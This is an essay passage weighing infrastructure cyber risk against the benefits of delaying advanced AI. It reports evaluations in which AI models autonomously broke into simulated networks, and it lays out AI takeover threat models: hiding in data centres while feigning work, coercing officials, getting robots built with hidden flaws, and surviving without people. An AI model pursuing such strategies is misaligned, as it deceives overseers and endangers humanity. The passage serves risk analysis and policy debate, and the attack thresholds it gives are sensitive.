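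The Polish result has other causes. In that simulation, any line carrying more than its rated capacity failed at once, whereas a real overloaded line heats up and sags. Its relay waits before disconnecting it, and waits longer if the overload is small. Grid operators must also be able to lose any single large component without a blackout. Texas keeps 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, and a 1 per cent rise in its peak demand would add only about 700. Huang and colleagues infer that the Polish model did not meet the requirement to survive any single loss. If they are right, the claim that a 1 per cent rise could black out a country deserves little weight.

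Their result depends on the protections working as designed and on the hijacked appliances being spread evenly across the grid. One of their tests also left less margin than their conclusion suggests. The simulated attacker controlled 20 per cent of demand and switched appliances on and then off, and the frequency settled at 61.7 hertz. They correctly say that this causes no immediate disconnection, but under the settings they list, generators disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz, so operators would have had only half a minute to respond. Disconnection would not necessarily have led to a blackout, because in the 30 per cent test, disconnecting some generators brought the frequency back down.

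Protections do sometimes fail. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely even though automatic load shedding had activated, according to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The cause was excessive voltage, not an attack, and cutting off customers tends to make high voltage worse. Nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning.

Hijacked appliances could probably cause controlled local outages, and perhaps a regional blackout if protections failed too. Breaking into eight million air conditioners may be possible, since about 17.5 million North American homes had smart thermostats in 2018, according to Soltan and colleagues. If each thermostat controlled two air conditioners, together they would control 35,000 megawatts, or 7 per cent of peak winter demand in the United States. A few companies run the services behind these thermostats. Defences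 can also improve. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes two algorithms that choose generator settings in advance so that no line overloads immediately after such an attack.

### Solar inverters

Hijacked solar inverters would cause the same imbalance by removing supply, so the thresholds are similar. The 500,000 home inverters in the earlier example could take 2.5 gigawatts off the grid in full sun, slightly less than the Texan reserve. Operators plan for the continental European grid to survive the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts.

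Some manufacturers have passed that level. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (DNV, 2025), a report for the trade body SolarPower Europe, found that more than a dozen manufacturers could each control well over 3 gigawatts of solar capacity. Forescout, the company that scanned for exposed solar devices, cites 4.5 gigawatts as the loss that would bring the European grid down to 49 hertz, where load shedding starts. That is under 2 per cent of Europe's solar capacity of about 270 gigawatts, or 900,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts at full output. An attack would need several times as many inverters on a cloudy day and would have no effect at night.

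An attack below the threshold may have no effect that customers notice. CERT Polska reports that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 of the wind and solar farms had stopped generating. Losing 60 might also leave the grid stable, but at some larger number customers would start to lose power.

Growth in solar power can also lower the threshold. The heavy spinning parts of conventional generators resist changes in frequency, which gives operators time to react, but solar panels have no such parts. Soltan and colleagues note that a less powerful attack is therefore enough when renewable sources supply a large share of the power. More solar inverters can thus give an attacker more capacity to disconnect and leave the grid less able to absorb the loss, unless operators add batteries or other equipment that steadies the frequency.

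### Cars that stop all at once

A hack that disables enough connected cars at once can stop all traffic on a road by blocking every lane. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated hacks of different sizes in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*. On a straight three-lane road, across a wide range of traffic levels and hack sizes, traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the simulations and slowed down in the rest. Few results fell in between, because traffic can keep moving until there is no gap left for a car to get through.

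They derived a formula for the chance that stopped cars block a road. It depends on the road's length *L*, the number of lanes *n*, the number of disabled cars per kilometre per lane *d*, and the distance *s* within which two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes leave no room to pass between them, which they set at 14 metres:

chance of blockage = 1 − [1 − *q*^(*n*−1)]^((*Ld*)^*n*), where *q* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*).

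The exponent (*Ld*)^*n* is roughly the number of ways to pick one disabled car from each lane. On a two-lane road it grows with the square of the number of disabled cars, so harm at first grows much faster than exposure. For a road one kilometre long:

| Disabled cars per km per lane | Chance that the road is blocked |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 12 | 98% |

Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. Up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, small pieces of the network broke off but most of it held together. At about 13, the network split into pieces of similar size with no way to drive between them, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. At about 20, almost every road was blocked. The critical density of 13 is about 10 per cent of what would fit on the roads bumper to bumper. New York has no experience of anything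 similar, since it has recorded at most about 30 accidents at once.

They also estimate that hacking all the cars from one of the four largest manufacturers during rush hour would have a more than 40 per cent chance of splitting the city. With two manufacturers, the chance would be more than 95 per cent. Both estimates assume a hacker could reach every car those companies had made. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) put the share of US vehicles that could connect to the internet at only 20 per cent. If that share applied to a manufacturer with a tenth of the cars, a hack would have stopped about 2 per cent of traffic, far below what it takes to split the city. The share rises as people replace old cars, so delaying advanced AI by a few years could mean that a hack causes gridlock rather than a local nuisance.

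The model covers the immediate aftermath, before anyone pushes a car to the kerb or tows it away. People would die because ambulances could not get through, but the gridlock would probably last hours or days. It is also cheap to prevent. If the city's connected cars were divided among 20 separate networks, breaking into one network would split the city less than 10 per cent of the time.

### Robots that infect each other

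In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two humanoid and two four-legged robot models made by Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, and it gave an intruder complete control. An infected robot could then search for other vulnerable robots nearby and infect them without further human help. Later that month Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes. No one is known to have released software that spread this way.

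Keeping machines off the internet doesn't stop an attack that uses a flaw like this, because the infection passes over short-range radio. How far it spreads depends on how many robots come within range of each other. Suppose each infected robot infects *R* others on average. If *R* is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 robots on average. If *R* is 0.9, it reaches 10. If *R* is above 1, it can spread through most of the robots that are in contact with each other. *R* might be well below 1 in a town with a few robots in separate buildings, but it would be far above 1 in a warehouse with 200 of the same model. Adding robots to the town does little harm until they start coming within range of each other.

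The physical harm would be modest today. One of the affected humanoids, the G1, weighs about 35 kilograms and runs for about two hours on a charge. An infection of factory arms or driverless lorries would be much worse, though those machines generally run software from different makers, and many have safety systems that stop them when a person comes close.

### How failures spread and what stops them

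Infrastructure systems also depend on each other. Water pumps and phone masts need electricity, and electricity companies use phone and data networks to run the grid. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models an idealised case of this dependence, with two random networks in which each node is paired with a node in the other network. If either node in a pair fails, both do. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

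A single random network in which each node has *k* links on average keeps its main body as long as more than 1/*k* of the nodes remain. For two interdependent networks of this kind, the fraction is about 2.46/*k*. With an average of four links per node, an attacker would have to remove 75 per cent of the nodes to break up the single network, but only about 39 per cent to destroy the pair. The pair also collapses abruptly, because failures in each network cause further failures in the other.

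Backup power makes real systems less fragile. A phone mast usually has a battery and a hospital has a diesel generator, so neither fails the moment the grid does. Parshani and colleagues showed later in 2010 that if a small enough share of nodes depend on the other network, the breakdown becomes gradual. But batteries last hours, and diesel runs out in days unless somebody delivers more. These backups mostly delay failure, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly crews can repair the original fault.

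Limited repair capacity is another reason harm may grow faster than exposure. Suppose a region's crews can restore 10 substations an hour. If an attack disconnects 30, the last one is back in three hours, and the outages add up to about 45 substation-hours. If it disconnects 3,000, the same crews need 300 hours, and the total is about 450,000 substation-hours. An attack 100 times larger does 10,000 times the harm. This happens only if the attack overwhelms the crews. If the 3,000 substations are spread evenly across 100 regions, each with its own crews, everyone has power again in three hours.

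Local controls limit the damage by making some actions impossible to perform remotely, or by working without a network. After a failure, manual operation lets staff run equipment before the computers are repaired. This helped the Ukrainian distributors, whose substations could still be operated by hand. A newer plant may have no staff on site and no hand controls, so automation can increase the harm even if attackers gain no new access.

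### From disruption to mass death

Even short blackouts kill some people. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) found about 90 more deaths than usual in New York during the August 2003 blackout, which lasted about a day in most of the city. That is a serious accident for a city of 8 million, but not the kind of catastrophe people fear from AI.

Puerto Rico is a better guide to the effects of a long outage. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018), a survey, found that the average household went 84 days without electricity between the hurricane in 2017 and the end of that year, more than 600 times as long as the Ukrainian outage of 2015. George Washington University researchers estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months, or roughly one in 1,100 people. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths.

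That estimate could be too high or too low. The hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, so the outage did not cause all the deaths. But Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and a country that had lost power everywhere would have no unaffected region to send them. Deaths might rise steeply once stocks of food, fuel and medicine ran out, and there is no modern example for estimating how steeply.

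An attack on the grid could cause deaths on this scale only if it kept the power off for months over an area too large for outsiders to help. One way attackers could attempt this is by repeatedly disrupting the recovery. Soltan and colleagues found that a sudden jump in demand can destabilise a grid that is restarting after a blackout. Operators could respond by reconnecting customers more slowly and keeping the power off in districts where demand is abnormal.

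Attackers could instead destroy equipment that is hard to replace. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remote command. The largest transformers can take years to replace, so losing a few hundred of them at once could cause a blackout that lasts years. But no publicly known attack has come close to that scale, and protection relays exist largely to prevent such damage. An attacker would have to defeat relays of many designs at many sites before operators noticed the first losses and disconnected the remaining transformers.

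Some attacks could kill many people without a long outage. A hack that made moving cars crash would be far deadlier than one that made them stop. If it crashed a million cars and one crash in a hundred killed one person, 10,000 people would die within minutes. The attackers would need to control a very large fleet all at once, but these deaths could occur even if people could still repair everything. Centrally updated vehicles are therefore more worrying than their record so far suggests. Attacks on chemical plants or dams could also cause sudden deaths, though usually near one site.

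### From mass death to extinction

Causing human extinction by breaking infrastructure would be much harder. Infrastructure would have to fail in nearly every country for years, and the survivors would have to be unable to feed themselves without it. About a billion people were alive in 1800, before electricity grids existed, and more than 700 million people live without electricity now. Many of those without electricity today still rely on fuel, fertiliser or food from industry elsewhere, so they would suffer too.

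*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that if the world lost its electricity and industry, yields of the main crops would fall by roughly a third to a half once stocks had run out. Cities would also have difficulty getting the food that farms still produced. Billions of people might starve. But a world that still grows half its crops can support many survivors, who could begin repairs.

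An attack would therefore need something else to kill the survivors, such as a nuclear war that began because a government mistook a blackout for the start of an invasion, or an enemy that kept hunting them. Turchin and Denkenberger's billions of hostile robots would be an enemy of that kind. In their scenario, though, the danger comes from an attacker making machines kill people, rather than from people losing what machines provide.

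Existential risk also includes a permanent collapse that leaves people alive, and nobody has good evidence on how likely the world would be to recover from losing most of its industry. Even so, on McAleese's rough figures, the added risk would cancel the benefit of delay only if there were about a 1% chance each year of an attack that went far beyond the Ukrainian, Polish or British cases and from which the world never recovered. Attacks on infrastructure seem very unlikely to add that much risk by themselves, although they could plausibly add a larger risk of disasters that kill thousands or even hundreds of thousands of people.

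## Attacks with existing AI while advanced AI is delayed

During a pause on building stronger AI, criminals and governments could keep using existing models to attack infrastructure while the number of connected machines grew. How much risk this adds depends on what existing models can do to operational technology. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has AI models attack simulated networks.

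### An office network and an industrial plant

AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's office network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that attacking it takes seven steps. The model starts each exercise with access to the network and gets no human help. AISI lets it use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

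Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete the office attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview could not complete the industrial attack, but it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computing section, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controllers.

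By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the office attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rate on the industrial attack could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

This improvement came between two versions of one model. Models also got further when AISI let them use more tokens, and AISI expects them to do even better with more than 100 million. A rule that only barred developers from releasing new models would therefore not prevent attackers from becoming more capable.

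In December, AISI published results from a harder simulation in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The simulated network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed. The newer model's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI spent five months building the simulation, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

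| Simulated target | Results published | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small office network | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Small office network | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Small office network | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Industrial control system | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
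| Hardened company network | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Hardened company network | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Hardened company network | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI released all three models in the last rows between July and November 2026, so the one that always failed and the one that always succeeded came out a few months apart.

### What the simulations leave out

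No security team defended any of these networks. The April and May tests also had few of the defensive tools that companies normally run, and they did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The December network had automated protection on its computers, but it had no cloud systems or real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. It was also an office network, so its results do not transfer directly to pumps and turbines.

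The missing defenders matter most when an attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt on a plant has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give

1 − 0.7^5 = 83 per cent.

In a simulation the failures cost nothing. At a real plant, staff might notice a failed attempt and shut the intruder out. If each failure has an even chance of ending the attack for good, then even unlimited attempts succeed only

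0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 46 per cent of the time.

But an attacker who does not care which plant fails can move on to the next one, and many attackers could afford to do so at a few hundred dollars per attempt.

AI systems succeed less often in tests that include some defences. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, added decoys, security software and monitoring to some of their simulated networks. The best system they tested, which used GPT-5.5, solved 31.7 per cent of the tasks that follow a break-in. It often set off decoys, and its results varied from run to run. Newer models are much better at breaking in but may not be much better at hiding. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. Irregular judged that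 the model could endanger real systems, although it had no success against fully hardened targets. Testers evidently use "hardened" for a wide range of defences, since the same model beat AISI's hardened network every time.

Completing the last step of a simulation also does not show how much physical harm a real attack would cause, since independent safeguards or manual operation might limit it. None of these tests measured the different task of keeping hundreds of plants out of action for months.

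However, AISI describes its December result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could all improve on it. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with the released models. They are a better guide to what will be possible with open models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

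### Real attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to a 24 November report, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. The NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. It also found them easy to detect but warned that later tools might be stealthier.

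Official evidence of this rise lagged behind the attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), which covered the NCSC's annual report on 3 November, reported that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching increase in their use by attackers. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated that increase to September. A lack of reported attacks in a given month is therefore weak evidence that none are under way.

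The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors. The attackers used existing AI, but an executive order directs the FBI to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests.

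The FBI's category of "critical infrastructure" is also wider than connected infrastructure. Its examples are government and law enforcement, whose computers mostly hold records. An attack on a police database counts towards the FBI's total even though the intruder gains no control over machinery.

The NCSC's judgement about good practice is reassuring only if organisations follow that practice. Many have left known weaknesses unfixed for years, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames the growing danger on this failure. The judgement also covers only the attacks that the NCSC knows about, which probably underrepresent stealthy attacks.

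Good security practice is harder to apply in an industrial plant than in an office. After the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, but some industrial controllers stay in service for decades, and their owners may have to stop the process to update them. The FBI recommends automatic containment, in which software cuts off a suspicious account or computer without waiting for a person. A false alarm does little harm if it cuts off a salesman's account, but it may cause an outage if it cuts off the controller of a water pump.

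### Stolen data and control of machinery

The FBI notice describes AI-assisted intrusions that begin with exploring a network and end with copying data out of it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NCSC's findings that some attacks caused downtime and others left the attackers with a foothold inside the network. Neither account includes a confirmed case in which AI-assisted attackers took control of a physical process, such as by opening a circuit breaker or changing a chemical dose. Such a case may still have occurred, since an operator may not know that an intruder used AI, and governments sometimes keep these cases secret.

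Motive may explain part of the gap. Criminals can sell stolen records or demand money for them, but stopping a turbine earns them nothing unless the owner pays to restart it. Governments at war have more reason to stop the turbine. Horne said the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, about 75 per cent of them with suspected links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. But those states already employ skilled hackers, and intruders blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 without today's AI. AI probably helps criminals, activists and small groups more, because they are short of skilled hackers.

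Data theft can also make physical attacks easier. Stolen passwords, network plans and maintenance records help an intruder move from the office network to the controllers, and attackers can hold that access until they want to use it. Mythos Preview's success on the industrial simulation suggests that AI can sometimes make this move without human help, at least when nobody is monitoring the network. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, a period that would fall within most proposed delays.

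### Why a longer wait could be more dangerous

If AI-assisted attackers have some chance of causing a disaster each month, the total risk grows with the length of the delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an attack that kills thousands is 0.1 per cent a month. A one-year delay then adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk, and a five-year delay adds about 5.8. The monthly chance would rise over the five years if exposure grew and nothing else changed.

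Bostrom's list of ways a pause might backfire includes longer exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce. He does not estimate the size of this effect. He also argues in the same paper that the world could become more dangerous just before advanced AI arrives, for example because specialised systems make it easier to build biological weapons or direct swarms of drones. He therefore favours short waits once AI has reached that level.

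More advanced AI could help defenders by finding and repairing flaws, monitoring networks around the clock and responding to intruders within seconds. These benefits would make delay the riskier choice only if the AI does what its owners want, defenders can use it at least as well as attackers can, and operators can install its repairs on their equipment. An AI can write a repair for a controller's software in an hour, but a utility may still need months to test it and install it at 400 pumping stations.

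The attacks would also have to be severe enough that they could threaten humanity's survival to outweigh the benefits of delay on McAleese's rough figures. The attacks that the FBI and the NCSC describe are nowhere near that severe. The argument is much stronger for someone who is mainly worried about blackouts and contaminated water, because those are far easier for an attacker to cause.

### Stronger AI would also strengthen attackers

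Attackers also benefit from better models, and their gains so far have been large. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached the highest level on its scale of cyber danger. Without human help, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI had placed earlier models one level lower.

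*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker can use an unreliable system against a thousand networks and profit from the three where it succeeds, whereas a defender who gives such a system control of one network bears the consequences of its mistakes. If Chismon is right, the next few generations of models could make attacks on infrastructure worse before any later generation reduces them.

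This weakens Bostrom's point but does not dispose of it, because a pause only postpones the stronger models. Suppose the chance of a disaster starts at 0.1 per cent a month and grows by a tenth each month until advanced AI arrives a year later and ends the danger. The monthly risks add up to about 2.1 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start holds the chance at 0.1 per cent for a year and so adds 1.2 points, but the climb still follows. The pause lowers the total only if defenders use the time well enough to cut the danger during the climb by more than

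1.2 ÷ 2.14 = 56 per cent.

A pause that began nine months into the climb would add 2.8 points, when only 0.8 points of the climb remained. Hardening that took effect after the pause could not offset the added 2.8 points, so it would also have to reduce the danger during the pause. These numbers are again invented, and they leave out any growth in exposure, which hardening would also have to offset.

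A real pause would not immediately stop the danger from growing either, because open models would keep catching up with the best closed ones unless the pause covered them too. The NCSC expects open models to match the abilities shown in the December test during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. Once they had caught up, however, attackers' tools would change much more slowly. AISI's tests now become outdated within months, and the NCSC regards any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A water company that replaces its controllers every ten years can't plan against a threat that changes so quickly.

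### Learning from limited attacks

A period of limited attacks might also leave the world better prepared for stronger AI. Attackers using existing models reveal which systems are weak, and most of the harm so far is recoverable. If those weaknesses remained until a far more capable AI found them, the world might not be able to recover. The autumn attacks were fairly useful as warnings because they were noisy and used familiar weaknesses that have known remedies. Simulations can provide some of the same lessons without victims, and AISI's December result prompted the NCSC to tell every organisation to reassess its risks.

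However, defenders do not always learn quickly enough. A cyberattack caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015, and the attackers caused another in 2016 with better software. Learning from attacks protects defenders only if they improve faster than the attackers, who also learn from each attempt.

Companies may also learn the wrong lessons from these attacks. A company that loses customer records to an AI-assisted thief will probably buy better protection for them, but it may not learn whether its staff could run the plant by hand with the controllers down. That skill could matter more in a severe attack.

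Delay gives people longer to learn from and adapt to the models already in use, but Bostrom points out that computing hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause. If developers then jump straight to a much more capable system, people will have no experience with the models in between. Releasing models more slowly would give them more of that experience than a complete pause followed by such a jump.

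## Whether robots and automated factories make an AI takeover easier

A misaligned advanced AI could try to take over by itself, using machinery installed during the delay to act physically or to keep itself running without people. How much the machinery would help depends on how capable the AI is and on whether it must break into the machines or already runs them with their owners' consent.

### An AI that needs its victims

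An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, chips and repairs. The chips would be especially hard to replace, according to AI Impacts, a research group. They last about five to seven years, and making them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies around the world at each step. Much of the necessary skill is known only to engineers who learned it on the job. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have a strong reason to keep these people alive. That reason weakens as robots and automated factories take over more of these jobs, and disappears once the AI can sustain itself without people.

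The AI could learn all the skills it needs before attacking. AI Impacts replies that people would notice, since an AI making chips or running its own power grid is much easier to spot than one lying about its goals. But this reply gets weaker as ordinary companies automate, because few people would be alarmed by an AI running a chip factory at the owner's request.

The AI might also manage without most of the supply chain. In an online exchange, one participant imagined that everyone on Earth died, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controlled remotely. The robots would collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the robots kept them cool and free of dust, so the AI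 would have a long time to work out how to make new ones. The other participant had expected the AI to fail within weeks, when the power grid did, but conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

That story only works if one chip can run a very capable AI, whereas the strongest current models need many chips linked together. If that becomes possible, delay matters because each year adds solar panels, chips and robots that the AI could scavenge. Better network security would not protect them, because the robots would physically pick them up.

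AI systems' dependence on human labor protects better against extinction than against takeover. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they wiped out the last person, but could plausibly control the world while people still did key physical work. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 the day after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people.

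Causing human extinction would require more machinery. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes that his team concluded an AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep going without human support. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to reach survivors who had deliberately isolated themselves, and robots would make that easier.

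### When AI could do without people

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee forecast very different dates for self-sufficiency. Their discussion in Asterisk shows the other disagreements that lead to this difference.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be self-sufficient? | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than 10% chance within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |
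| What holds humanoid robots back? | Mostly the AI that controls them | Hands, balance, durability and the cost of repairs |
| Can AI replace engineers' unwritten knowledge? | Yes, through training on the job or trial and error | Perhaps, but recovering it could take decades |
| Who does the last 1% of physical work? | General-purpose robots | People, for a long time, because a simple robot with a human helper is cheaper |

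Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with full human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. He has seen promising robots spread slowly before. Six years ago he visited a university where small delivery robots made by the company Starship carried lunches along the pavements, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major breakthrough.

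Durability matters so much to him because robots that maintain one another also have to do useful work. Suppose each robot works for seven days before something breaks. If a repair takes another robot one day, including making the spare part, the fleet spends a seventh of its labour on repairs. If a repair takes seven days, the robots do nothing but repair each other. Companies can use a robot that breaks weekly as long as people fix it, but an AI trying to survive alone may not be able to.

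Cotra thinks thousands of robots that are not very useful now would become useful at once if AI learned to control them well. She also expects there to be money for automation, because AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply and automation could help build new chip factories faster. Lee doubts automation would help much. He suspects chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and employ people mainly to deal with breakdowns.

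Counterpoint found that fewer than a fifth of humanoids now go to factories and warehouses, which fits Lee's account. This is weaker evidence against Cotra, who expects a sudden improvement when the software gets better. But her forecast assumes large gains in AI's general intelligence over the same ten years. A delay that prevented those gains would probably postpone self-sufficiency too, so it is a mistake to assume that delaying advanced AI would leave her date unchanged.

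### Power without robots

An AI that lacked robots could use people. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems without bodies, and no cleverer than skilled humans, could still overpower everyone. He starts with their number. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run a great many copies on the same machines. For a human-level AI built around 2036, he assumes 10³⁰ calculations to train it and 10¹⁴ a second to run it:

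10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, each with the skills of a well-paid professional. That number is equal to roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need a safe place to operate, which Karnofsky calls an AI headquarters. They could earn money by trading or research and pay people to rent buildings and servers. They could win over some helpers with promises and threaten others, including political leaders. They could also hide inside a company's data centre while appearing to work for the company. From a headquarters, they could build factories and military equipment, or get people to manufacture robots with hidden flaws that let the AI take control later. Karnofsky calls this speculative, and it relies on the large assumption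 that the AI systems would cooperate against humanity.

The more people an AI recruits, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each recruit has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 37 per cent with 100 recruits, but only 0.004 per cent with 1,000. However, most recruits would not need to know whom they worked for, so they would have nothing to report. An electrician, for example, might wire a data centre for a company he had never heard of.

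The number of people an AI needs is therefore at least as important as the number of robots. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She worries most about that number falling to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall so far before full automation, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, an AI that needs ore from a mine in Chile would still need someone at that mine.

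Lee accepts that AI could run a society of willing people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would not put up with this, but they might have little choice in an open takeover.

A shortage of robots makes a takeover slower and gives people more chances to notice and resist it. The shortage would be a serious obstacle for an AI that had to act within weeks, but a much smaller one for an AI with several years and plenty of money.

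### How fast robots could build more robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how quickly an AI could go from directing people to running a fully robotic economy. In the first stage, AI gives human workers constant, detailed advice, which might double what the average worker produces and triple what the average firm gets from its workers. Moving office workers into manual jobs could double output again. Together, these gains would multiply physical output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10, without requiring better robots.

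Robots would then build factories that make more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that the number could double in about a year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control the machines. One of its two methods compares the value of factories' output with their cost. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their plant and equipment, so they could in principle reproduce that plant and equipment in about two years. Having skilled AI run the factories day and night might shorten that to a year or less.

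The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to between one and two years to account for building the robot factories, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human planners.

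Both estimates are probably optimistic for an AI on its own. Much of what factories make is food, clothing and medicine, which cannot be used to build another factory, and the first method leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that factories depend on. Both estimates also assume that robots can do every physical task, which Lee and Cotra disagree about. Forethought expects the pace to increase as robots improve, perhaps until their number doubles in days or weeks, but it bases that limit on how fast fruit flies and rats breed rather than on any machine.

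If robots could multiply this fast, the number that existed when advanced AI arrived would matter less. The head start from a larger stock is

head start = doubling time × log₂(later stock ÷ earlier stock).

At recent growth rates, a five-year delay would leave 1.4 to 1.5 times as many industrial robots. The extra robots would save an AI only about six months if it could double their number every year. They would save about three years if doubling took six years, but the AI would then also need far longer to build whatever else it lacked. Faster-growing types of robot could matter more. A humanoid fleet 100 times larger would save between six and seven years at a steady one-year doubling time, though less if robot production sped up.

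These figures cover only robots that an AI uses to build more robots. In a quick attack, such as seizing a city within a week, the machines already in place matter most, because a doubling of factory output next year would come too late to help.

### Where machinery makes the most difference

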